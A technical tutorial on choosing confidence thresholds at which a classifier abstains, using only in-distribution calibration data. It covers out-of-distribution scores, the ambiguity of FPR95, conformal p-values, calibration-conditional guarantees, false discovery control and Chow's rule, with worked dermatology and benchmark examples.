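# Setting abstention thresholds from confidence scores using only in-distribution data

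## What the threshold decides and what data there is to set it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer, so one trained on 26 skin conditions will name one of the 26 for any photograph, even one of a 27th condition or a kitchen table. An abstaining classifier computes a confidence score for each input and answers only when the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, it hands the input to a person or falls back on a cautious default. The same rule can apply to a language model's replies. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who showed in 1970 that the best two-class classifier with an option to abstain puts a threshold on the probability of the class given the input.

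The skin classifier comes from *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case has up to six photographs that medical assistants took with consumer cameras. The 26 most common conditions account for about 80% of cases. The rest are spread over 199 rare conditions, some with a single case, far too few to train on. The team wanted the system to detect when a patient had one of these rare conditions so that it could abstain and defer to a clinician. This arrangement is usual in medical imaging. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) describes deferral as a confidence threshold, with the model answering above it and a human below it.

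A *familiar input* comes from the distribution used to train the model and compute its threshold, such as a case of one of the 26 conditions. A *novel input* belongs to a class or kind absent from that distribution, such as a case of one of the 199. Researchers call these inputs "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

### From logits to a score

A neural classifier computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Three common scores can be computed from just the largest logit, M, and the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all classes, S, where zᵢ is the logit for class i.

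*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the *maximum softmax probability* as a baseline for this job. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and this score is the largest of them, exp(M)/S. The *maximum logit*, from *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019), is M. The *energy score*, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), is log S, or T·log Σ exp(zᵢ/T) with a "temperature" T that can be left at 1. The energy is the negative of this quantity, and Liu and colleagues flip its sign so that familiar inputs score higher. Every score here follows that convention, although many papers use the opposite one.

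For a three-class classifier with logits (4, 2, 1), S = 54.60 + 7.39 + 2.72 = 64.71. The last column shows what happens when every logit drops by 3.

| Score | Formula | Logits (4, 2, 1) | Logits (1, −1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | exp(M)/S | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Maximum logit | M | 4 | 1 |
| Energy score (T = 1) | log S | 4.170 | 1.170 |

The softmax score depends only on the gaps between logits, so the drop does not change it. The other two scores fall by 3. The three scores are related by the equation log(softmax score) = M − log S, which here gives 4 − 4.170 = −0.170. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that the energy score at T = 1 always exceeds M, by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.10 for three classes.

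A threshold therefore belongs to one score on one model. Liu and colleagues show a familiar photograph and a novel one whose softmax scores are 1.0 and 0.99 and whose energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. A threshold of 9 separates the two by energy score but is useless for softmax scores, which never exceed 1. A softmax score of 0.9 also doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average score was 91%. The threshold has to be set from data because it can't be read off the score's scale.

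### What a threshold can control

The rule itself is short. Choose a threshold t, answer if the score is at or above t, and abstain otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it this way, with "don't know" as the output on abstention. (Liu and colleagues reject an input that lands exactly on the threshold, which matters only when scores tie.)

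Three error rates depend on t:

- The *false rejection rate* is the share of familiar inputs that score below t, on which the system abstains.
- The *missed-novelty rate* is the share of novel inputs that score at or above t, which the system answers.
- The *selective error* is the error rate among the inputs that the system answers.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients in the 80/20 mix above, and its threshold gives a false rejection rate of 5%, a missed-novelty rate of 50% and an error rate of 10% on the familiar cases the system answers. These rates are invented. Of the 800 patients with familiar conditions, the system needlessly refers 40 to the clinician and answers 760, 76 of them wrongly. Of the 200 patients with rare conditions, it refers 100 to the clinician and gives the other 100 a wrong diagnosis. In total, it answers 860 patients and is wrong about 176 of them, or about 20%.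 Someone who had measured selective error only on familiar cases would have expected 10%.

As t rises, the false rejection rate rises or stays the same, and the missed-novelty rate falls or stays the same. Selective error usually falls too, if the score tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. The medical image model in *MedJev* (2026) is right on 62.33% of its test cases when it answers all of them, and on 92.67% when it answers only the 14.4% with the highest confidence scores. A clinician then reads the other 85.6%.

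Lowering one of the three rates can raise another. For example, abstaining on a familiar input that the model would have got wrong lowers the selective error but raises the false rejection rate. Such inputs are common when classes look alike. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the softmax spreads its probability over similar classes, so a familiar photograph can get a low score because its exact class is hard to tell. Paplhám and colleagues derive a different ideal score for each goal. For reducing selective error, it is the expected loss at each input. For detecting novel inputs, it is the ratio of the input's density under the novel distribution to its density under the familiar one. An input can score low on one and high on the other, so whoever sets the threshold has to say which rate it is meant to limit.

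*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to pose the problem, even for selective error alone. One is to cap the error and answer as many inputs as possible. The other is to fix a minimum *answer rate*, the share of inputs answered (called "coverage" in the literature), and minimise the error.

What one can control depends on what one has collected.

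| Quantity | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| False rejection rate | Familiar inputs, no class labels |
| Missed-novelty rate | Novel inputs |
| Selective error on familiar inputs | Familiar inputs with correct class labels |

The in-distribution data should be a *calibration set*, which is a set of examples held out from training and used only to compute the threshold. A model tends to be more confident on examples it has trained on, so a threshold computed from their scores would be too high.

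The first row needs no class labels, but someone still has to confirm that each patient has one of the 26 conditions. Even ImageNet's validation set, which researchers routinely use as a sample of familiar inputs, includes images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 2,597 of the 50,000 images that an earlier relabelling could not place in any class. It confirmed that 655 of them, about 1.3% of the full set, show an identifiable thing outside every class. One is a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray".

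### Why the novel inputs are missing

The row for missed novelty is the difficult one because samples of novel inputs are hard to get. According to *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017), either the designer doesn't know in advance what they will be, or the space of possibilities is too large to cover. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) adds that what counts as novel depends on the particular trained model as well as the field, and that collecting realistic examples can be expensive, sensitive or infeasible.

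A designer can of course gather *some* novel inputs. The trouble is that these speak for their own kind. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and during training also showed it street-view house numbers as examples of things to be unsure about. At a threshold that answered 95% of familiar photographs, the missed-novelty rate on house numbers fell from 86.3% to 0.2%. On two sets of photographs that the classifier had not met in training, it *rose*, from 86.4% to 90.1% and from 86.0% to 89.5%. Someone who had tested only on house numbers would have thought the problem solved. (This experiment changed the model rather than the threshold, but a threshold tuned on house numbers would inherit the same blindness.)

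The dermatology project is a partial exception, since a clinic's records do contain some rare conditions. Guha Roy and colleagues used them in training, and put each rare condition in only one of the training, validation and test sets. That split imitates the hard case, in which a new patient has a rare condition that is missing from the records.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Benchmarks include novel inputs because their makers choose a second dataset and treat it as novel. Papers differ on whether "positive" means novel or in-distribution, so readers need to check each paper's definition to interpret its detection results.

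Liu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Rozumnyi and colleagues all call familiar inputs positive. The true positive rate is then one minus the false rejection rate, and the false positive rate is the missed-novelty rate. Paplhám and colleagues call novel inputs positive, which makes the false positive rate the false rejection rate. The OpenOOD benchmark suite switched from calling familiar inputs positive in *OpenOOD* (2022) to calling novel inputs positive in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Guarrera and colleagues use "false alarms" to mean rejected familiar inputs, and label them both type-1 errors and false negatives in a single heading.

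The clash makes one popular metric ambiguous, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95 or FPR@95). If familiar inputs are positive, FPR95 is the missed-novelty rate at the threshold where the system answers 95% of familiar inputs. If novel inputs are positive, it is the false rejection rate at the threshold where the system catches 95% of novel inputs. *What Information Matters?* (2026) uses the second definition. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn that papers report both metrics under the same name, and that some never state which class is positive.

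In an artificial example, familiar scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and novel scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 1.36 answers 95% of familiar inputs but misses 25% of novel ones. A threshold of 3.29 catches 95% of novel inputs but rejects 61% of familiar ones. The same detector therefore has an FPR95 of 25% if familiar inputs count as the positive class, and 61% if novel inputs do.

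Only the 1.36 threshold is available at design time, because it comes from familiar scores alone. The 3.29 threshold requires the distribution of novel scores. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, sets its threshold this second way, using the scores of anomalies it has injected. That is legitimate as a measurement, but it can't be done for anomalies that have not happened yet.

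### How AUROC avoids the choice

The most widely reported metric, AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, which is 0.91 in the bell-curve example. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping the positive class and negating the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so the naming clash does not affect it.

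Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". This makes it useful for comparing scores, since a comparison should not depend on how cautious one lab chooses to be, but deployment still requires a threshold. Adding 100 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but moves the right threshold by 100. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use simulated detectors to show that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the two groups, and that two detectors with perfect AUROCs can differ greatly in how far the threshold can be off before they make errors.

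They also object that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each novel dataset, whereas a deployed system uses one threshold for everything. This objection applies to the version of FPR95 that sets the threshold from novel scores. If the threshold is set from familiar inputs, it stays the same for every novel dataset, and only the reported missed-novelty rate changes.

### What has to stay the same

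Any threshold computed from past familiar inputs relies on future familiar inputs resembling them. This assumption is usually stated as *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration and new inputs would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a single pile of patient records, even though these draws are not independent. The assumption fails if the calibration cases come from one clinic and the new ones from a clinic with different patients or cameras.

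*Covariate shift* is a change in how inputs look while the correct label for each input stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still call a dog. Such an input no longer follows the calibration distribution, but it still belongs to a known class, so ideally the system would answer it.

*Label shift* is a change in how common each class is while the inputs within each class stay the same. A skin clinic sees label shift when eczema becomes more common in winter but looks the same as it did in summer. Guarrera and colleagues found that a single threshold rejects some classes much more often than others, so label shift can change the overall false rejection rate.

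## Fixing the share of familiar inputs that are answered

Familiar inputs alone are enough to fix the false rejection rate, and the usual way to set a novelty detector's threshold is to fix that rate at 5%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the procedure is:

1. Compute the confidence score of each calibration example.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the 50th lowest score as the threshold.

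The threshold is the 5th percentile of the calibration scores. The system abstains on any input that scores below it, which would include 49 of the 1,000 calibration examples. If new familiar inputs resemble the calibration examples, the system will answer about 95% of them too. In *DSDE*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the threshold as the smallest value s for which at least a fraction α of the scores are at or below s. Here α is 0.05.

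The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it works for softmax, logit and energy scores, even though their ranges are very different.

### Why training examples won't do

A threshold computed from training examples is too high, and the error can be large. Suppose new familiar inputs have normally distributed scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but training examples average 3.5 with the same spread. A threshold at the 5th percentile of the training scores would be 1.86, and 12.6% of new familiar inputs would fall below it instead of the intended 5%.

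The mistake is much worse with some scores. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) presents a detector for translation systems and chatbots. One version compares the model's output probabilities on a new text with those on a reference set of training texts, and bases the score on the closest match. Each reference text matches itself perfectly, so a threshold computed from those texts would equal the best possible score, and the system would reject nearly every new text.

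Papers are not always careful about this. Geng and colleagues' formula runs over the training inputs, although their algorithm takes validation data.

### Why 95%

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) were early users of the 95% convention. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* presents their detector, ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it. The paper measures the missed-novelty rate at the threshold where 95% of familiar images are answered, and gives no reason for the number where it defines the metric. The 5% left unanswered matches the customary significance level in statistics, which is also only a convention.

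Under the 95% convention, a classifier can reject familiar inputs unnecessarily, as one of ODIN's easiest tests shows. The test gave images of random noise to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. At the 95% threshold, ODIN missed 0.0% of the noise images, but its "detection error", the average of the false rejection and missed-novelty rates, was 2.5%. All of that error came from rejecting 5% of the familiar photographs. The AUROC was 99.9%, so a lower threshold could have accepted many of those photographs while missing almost none of the noise images, but someone with only familiar photographs could not have known this.

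Darrin and colleagues answer at least 80% of familiar texts instead of 95%. Their reason is that even carefully prepared datasets may contain a significant share of outliers, so they are willing to discard more of the tail. (They also set this threshold on the training set, with the risk just described.)

The bell-curve example from the previous section, with familiar scores averaging 3 and novel scores averaging 0 with twice the spread, shows how much depends on the percentage:

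| Familiar inputs answered | Threshold | Novel inputs answered |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.16 | 14% |
| 95% | 1.36 | 25% |
| 99% | 0.67 | 37% |

Scores on familiar inputs determine the first two columns but not the third. As Bomatter, Geary and Gouk point out in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), someone with familiar data alone can only pick a false rejection rate that seems tolerable. In the skin clinic, the natural way to pick it is to ask how many needless referrals the clinicians can handle.

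### Comparison with the three-sigma rule

A common alternative puts the threshold three standard deviations below the mean familiar score. If the scores are normally distributed, this rejects 0.135% of familiar inputs. Rejecting 5% would take only 1.645 standard deviations. In the bell-curve example, the three-sigma threshold is 0, and the system answers half of novel inputs.

The figure of 0.135% assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which confidence scores often don't have. The logarithm of a softmax score, for instance, can't exceed zero but can fall far below it. Suppose its distance below zero follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The standard deviation is then also 1, the three-sigma threshold is −4, and the share of familiar inputs below it is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, about 14 times the expected 0.135%. The rule can also reject too few inputs. If softmax scores have mean 0.7 and standard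 deviation 0.25, the threshold is −0.05, which is below any possible score, so the system never abstains. For scores of arbitrary shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the rule rejects at most 10% of familiar inputs. The percentile rule is meant to reject 5% whatever the shape.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed makes it possible to set a threshold for a very low rejection rate from few examples. Fifty examples give a usable mean and standard deviation, from which one can extrapolate to a rejection rate of 0.135%. A rule based on sorted scores needs at least 740 examples to guarantee a rate that low, because with fewer it can do so only by rejecting nothing. However, the extrapolation is only as good as the normal fit in the far tail, and fifty examples contain almost no evidence about that fit.

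### The conformal p-value

The percentile rule promises "about" 95%. A small change to it gives an exact bound for any number of calibration examples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the *conformal p-value* of a new input x with score s(x) as

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration examples. A low p-value means that few familiar examples scored as low as this input. The system abstains when p(x) is at most α.

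Suppose the two lowest scores among 20 calibration examples are 3.1 and 4.4, and α = 0.05. A new input that scores 4.0 has one calibration score below it, so its p-value is 2/21, or 0.095. This is above α, so the system answers. An input that scores 2.5 has none below it, so its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the system abstains.

The "+1" counts the new input along with the calibration examples it is ranked against. Without it, the p-values would be 1/20 and 0, and the system would abstain on both inputs. Abstaining on every input that scores below the second-lowest of 20 calibration scores rejects 2 in 21 familiar inputs on average, or 9.5%, which is nearly twice the target. A p-value of 0 would also imply that no familiar input ever scores that low, which 20 examples can't establish.

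Geng and colleagues leave out the "+1" but abstain only when the p-value is strictly below α, which makes up for the omission at some sample sizes. With 1,000 calibration examples, their rule gives the same threshold as the corrected rule. With 50, it rejects 3 in 51 familiar inputs on average, or 5.9%.

The conformal threshold is the ℓth lowest score, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)α is 50.05, so the threshold is the 50th lowest score, as before. At the same α, with fewer than 19 examples, ℓ is 0 and the system never abstains, because such a small set can't support a 5% claim.

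### Why false rejections stay below the chosen level

The proof relies on symmetry. It combines the n calibration scores and the score of one new familiar input into a single list of n + 1 scores. Each score's rank is the number of scores in the list at or below it. The numerator of the conformal p-value is the new input's rank.

If the inputs are exchangeable, the new input's score is as likely as any other to have a low rank. When no scores tie, exactly ℓ of the n + 1 scores have rank ℓ or lower, so the new score is among them with probability ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α because ℓ is at most (n + 1)α. The system abstains exactly when the new score is among these ℓ, so it falsely rejects a familiar input with probability at most α.

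Ties can only help, because tied scores all get the highest rank in their group. At most ℓ scores can therefore have rank ℓ or lower, and ties can make that number smaller.

The argument relies on a few conditions:

- The model and the score are fixed before anyone uses the calibration set. Choosing among several scores by how they perform on that set would break the symmetry.
- The new familiar input is exchangeable with the calibration examples.
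- The level α is fixed in advance.

The bound on false rejections holds however poor the score is. A detector that gave every input a random number would meet it, as would one built on a badly trained model. Bomatter and colleagues note this about their own detector, which maps images to noise with a generative model and tests whether the noise looks normal. A poorer generative model should let more novel inputs through, but it doesn't affect control of false rejections.

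The calibration set should also contain only familiar inputs. Novel inputs in the set usually lower the threshold. Suppose 13 of 1,000 calibration images are novel, about the share of out-of-class images in ImageNet's validation set, and all 13 get the lowest scores. The 50th lowest score is then only the 37th lowest among the 987 familiar images, and the average false rejection rate falls to 37/988, or 3.7%. The 5% bound still holds, but the lower threshold lets in more novel inputs.

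### The average and the set one actually has

The probability in the proof is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input, so the rule gives only an *average guarantee*. If many clinics each collected their own calibration set and followed the rule, their false rejection rates would average at most 5%. But each clinic collects a single set and uses it for months. If that set happens to contain unusually high scores, the threshold will be too high for every patient during that time.

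Bates and colleagues illustrate the problem with a researcher who buys one expensive dataset and can learn little from the average guarantee about how the system will behave with it. A *calibration-conditional guarantee* bounds the false rejection rate for the calibration set actually used, and the bound holds with a stated probability, such as 90%, over the draw of that set.

If the threshold is the ℓ-th smallest of n calibration scores, the realised false rejection rate exactly follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. This rate is the share of all familiar inputs that score below the threshold. For a randomly drawn familiar input, the share of familiar inputs that score below it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The realised rate therefore behaves like the ℓ-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which has this Beta distribution. The result requires independent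 calibration examples and scores without ties. Bates and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Vladimir Vovk.

For n = 1,000 and a 5% target, the false rejection rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution. Its mean is 50/1,001, just under 5%, its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, and its 90th percentile is 5.9%. If 100 clinics each drew their own 1,000 examples, about 48 of them would have a false rejection rate above 5%, and about 10 would have one above 5.9%.

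A clinic that wants more certainty can use a lower threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm tries a rank, looks up the 90th percentile of the corresponding Beta distribution, and moves to a lower rank if that percentile exceeds 5%, or to a higher one if that would keep the percentile within 5%. For 1,000 examples it stops at the 41st lowest score, where the chance that the realised rate exceeds 5% is about 8%. With the 42nd, the chance would be nearly 11%, too high for 90% confidence.

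| Calibration examples | Rank for 5% on average | Middle 80% of realised rates | Rank for 5% with 90% confidence | Average rate at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5th | 2.5% to 7.8% | 2nd | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50th | 4.1% to 5.9% | 41st | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 500th | 4.7% to 5.3% | 472nd | 4.7% |

Being 90% confident that the system will refuse fewer than 5% of familiar inputs requires lowering the threshold, which means it also answers more novel inputs. This effect is large with 100 examples and small with 10,000. With fewer than 45 examples, no example's score is a low enough threshold to give that confidence.

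A lower target rejection rate requires more calibration data. The relative spread of the realised rate is roughly 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of calibration examples below the threshold. With 1,000 examples, the spread is about 14% of a 5% target but 32% of a 1% target. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 examples, a 1% target can quite possibly produce a realised rate above 1.5%.

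### Choosing the level afterwards

Rank 41 is valid only for someone who chose 5% before looking at the scores. In practice, people often plot the scores, try a few thresholds and choose one. To allow for this, Bates and colleagues derive bounds that hold for all thresholds at once. These bounds replace each p-value with a larger one. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

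Their formula for that version, which adapts an inequality due to Simes, puts the 5% threshold at the 33rd lowest score. This is lower than the 41st because this version lets the user choose later. A more familiar tool, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.039 here. That lowers the threshold to the 11th lowest score, because adding a fixed amount suits middling scores, where nobody would put a threshold, better than low ones.

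An engineer can also plot the result as a curve that shows an upper bound on the false rejection rate at each threshold, and choose a threshold from it without using p-values. In one simulated example with 1,000 calibration points, the curve shows that rejecting every input with a score below −0.5 is likely to keep the false rejection rate below 2.5%.

### A check on house numbers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested the Beta formula on real images. They took the extra set of more than 530,000 images from SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, and split it into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each calibration set, they computed the p-value rule and measured the false rejection rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images.

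The target was 10%, for which the formula predicts a Beta(1000, 9001) distribution. Its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so about 80% of calibration sets should give a rate between 9.6% and 10.4%. The 53 measured rates scattered around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had parameters very close to the predicted ones.

All 53 sets came from the same pool of images, so exchangeability held by design. The experiment confirms how much chance in drawing a calibration set affects the results. It was not meant to test what happens when images start coming from a different camera.

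Novello and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to benchmark results. A benchmark's familiar test set is also a finite sample, so a reported false rejection rate can be too low by chance. They replaced each measured rate with an upper bound from Bates and colleagues and recomputed two standard metrics, AUROC and FPR95. FPR95 here treats novel inputs as the positive class, so it is the false rejection rate when the system catches 95% of them.

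The table shows their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on novel images that the OpenOOD benchmark classes as "near", meaning relatively similar to the familiar ones. The corrections use 99% confidence. The nearest-neighbour score, which was not introduced earlier, measures the distance between the network's internal representations of an input and of the closest training example.

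| Score | AUROC | Corrected AUROC | False rejections when catching 95% of novel inputs | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.7% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Maximum logit | 86.9% | 85.8% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Energy | 86.9% | 85.9% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.7% | 89.7% | 34.5% | 36.7% |

The AUROC corrections are about one point here and up to about two elsewhere in the benchmark. Novello and colleagues observe that new methods often claim the state of the art by a fraction of a point, which is a fair warning. But the correction does not test whether one method beats another. All the methods are scored on the same familiar images, so an easy test set raises all their scores together, and the order of the methods in the table is the same after the correction. The correction also covers only the familiar images. The novel images are a finite sample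 too, and the correction does not remove the effect of chance in that sample.

AUROC drops more on small test sets. Many of the anomaly-detection datasets in the ADBench collection are far smaller than an image benchmark. At 95% confidence, the AUROC of the isolation forest, a widely used detector, fell from 0.70 to 0.54 on the Hepatitis dataset, which is close to guessing, but only from 0.78 to 0.72 on the donors dataset.

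### Several scores for one input

Detectors often compute several scores for each input, from different layers of a network or from different models. Abstaining whenever any one score is too low increases the share of familiar inputs rejected. Geng and colleagues, for example, use a library of seven models. If each model independently rejected 5% of familiar inputs, this rule would reject about 30% of them. Real models reject some of the same inputs, so the combined rate would be lower than that, but it could still exceed 5%.

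Adding the scores avoids the inflation but can miss novel inputs. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example with two scores that are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 for familiar inputs. Suppose a kind of novel input raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The sum then has the same distribution as for familiar inputs, so a threshold that abstains on 5% of familiar inputs also abstains on only 5% of these novel ones. Their alternative turns each of the K scores into a conformal p-value and sorts the p-values. In its basic form, it abstains if the smallest is at most α/K, or the second smallest is at most 2α/K, and so on.

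Reehorst and Schniter use a detector that computes 12 scores per image, three for each of four rotations. They combine these into one total that gives extra weight to very low scores, which suggest an unfamiliar input. They first convert each score to a z-value, the point on a standard bell curve that matches the score's percentile among the training examples. With their settings, a z-value of −3 lowers the total by 4.5, while a z-value of +1 raises it by only about 0.28.

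The formula treats the 12 scores as independent, which Reehorst and Schniter don't expect to be true. The guarantee still holds because they calibrate last. After settling the formula, they compute the combined number for a fresh validation set and pick the rank from the Beta distribution as above, treating the combined number like any other score. For the same reason, using training examples for the z-values doesn't affect the guarantee, provided that the final threshold comes from examples that played no part in building the score.

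With house numbers as the familiar images and 5% of them rejected, the new formula detected 84.7% of novel images on average across four datasets, compared with 75.0% for the original way of combining the same scores. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the gain was small, from 80.4% to 81.6%. These experiments set the threshold on the familiar test images themselves, so they compare ways of combining scores but don't test the false-rejection guarantee.

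Geng and colleagues instead estimate, for each input, how many of the seven models classify it as familiar, and relax the cut-off accordingly. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the missed-novelty rate from 11.07% for the best single model to 3.31%. They acknowledge that the method can reject a larger share of familiar inputs, and rely on experiments to show that the answer rate on these inputs stays near the target.

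### Many inputs at once

A deployed system compares every new input with the same calibration set, so the p-values of different inputs are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be high, all new p-values tend to be low. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two familiar inputs is 1/(n + 2) for n calibration examples, or about 0.001 when n is 1,000.

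A correlation this small still matters when there are many inputs. With 10,000 familiar inputs and a 5% target, the system should reject about 500. If the p-values were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be 22. Because they share a calibration set, it is 72. Most of this uncertainty comes from the single draw of the calibration set, so collecting more inputs doesn't average it away.

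Some tests on whole batches become unreliable because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any novel input, assumes they are independent. For a large batch with three times as many inputs as the calibration set, Bates and colleagues calculate that a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate would be at least 71.7%. They also derive a correction that restores the 5% rate on average.

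When the aim is to pick out individual novel inputs from a batch, the *false discovery rate* may be more useful than the false rejection rate. It is the expected proportion of familiar inputs among those the system flags as novel, where the proportion counts as zero if nothing is flagged. This is the rate that matters to the person reviewing the flagged cases. In the clinic example from the previous section, the system abstained on 140 patients, 40 of whom had familiar conditions, so 29% of the referrals were needless even though the false rejection rate was 5%.

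The standard way to control it is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. For a batch of m inputs and a target α:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each input and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

The cut-off therefore depends on the batch. When many inputs have low p-values, the procedure can use a higher cut-off, because a few familiar inputs will make up only a small share of those it flags. When the whole batch is familiar, any flag is a false discovery, so the procedure must flag nothing in at least a fraction 1 − α of such batches. A fixed 5% threshold would flag about 5% of the inputs in each of them. However, the system has to collect a batch before deciding, which suits a nightly review of transactions better than a chatbot.

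Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini and Hochberg's method works when p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set, which moves them all the same way, though it doesn't work for every kind of dependence. With a shared calibration set, the false discovery rate is at most the target α times the familiar share of the batch. If α is 20% and 80% of the clinic's patients are familiar, the limit is 16%. The proof requires the familiar inputs to be independent of one another and of the calibration set, but novel inputs may depend on each other.

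This result does not hold when one input has several scores. Magesh and colleagues explain that the p-values from those scores depend on each other through the input as well as the calibration set, so the property the proof relies on fails. Their method uses the Benjamini–Hochberg comparison but needs adjusted cut-offs and a separate proof. It also controls a different quantity, the chance of rejecting a single familiar input.

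A conformal p-value computed from n calibration examples can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which limits what the procedure can flag. With 1,000 calibration examples, a batch of 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, it can't flag anything unless at least ten inputs qualify together. A single novel input would go unflagged, no matter how unusual it was. Catching it would take at least 9,999 calibration examples.

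The false discovery guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. To get one that holds for at least 90% of sets, Bates and colleagues run the procedure on their enlarged, calibration-conditional p-values. They compared the two approaches on seven datasets, with calibration sets of up to 2,000 examples and test batches that were 10% outliers. The target was 20%, and they used a variant of the procedure that estimates the familiar share of the batch and relaxes the cut-off to match. Three of the datasets show the range of results:

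| Dataset | Type of p-value | Mean false discovery rate | 90th percentile across calibration sets | Outliers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | Average | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% |
| Credit card fraud | Calibration-conditional | 16.2% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | Average | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% |
| Digits | Calibration-conditional | 5.2% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | Average | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% |
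| Shuttle | Calibration-conditional | 16.3% | 19.8% | 98.0% |

The stronger guarantee barely reduces detections on Shuttle, where outliers are easy to spot, but it eliminates most of them on Digits. On a fourth dataset, ALOI, both versions met the 20% target, with mean false discovery rates of 2.5% and 0.1%. These rates were low because both versions flagged almost nothing, and they found 0% of the outliers, to three decimal places.

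## Bounding the error rate among answered inputs

A system can answer 95% of familiar inputs and get half of those answers wrong. To control wrong answers, one can limit the selective error (the error rate among answered inputs) instead of the false rejection rate. This requires familiar inputs with correct class labels but no novel inputs, so the limit applies only to familiar inputs.

### Chow's rule

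The oldest method, Chow's rule, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and c to an abstention, where c is between 0 and 1. If the most likely class is correct with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. The rule is therefore to answer when p exceeds 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with c = 0.2. The classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the classifier only has to determine which side of each cut-off the probability is on.

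Chow's rule also keeps the selective error, the error rate among answered inputs, below c, because each answered input has an error probability below c.

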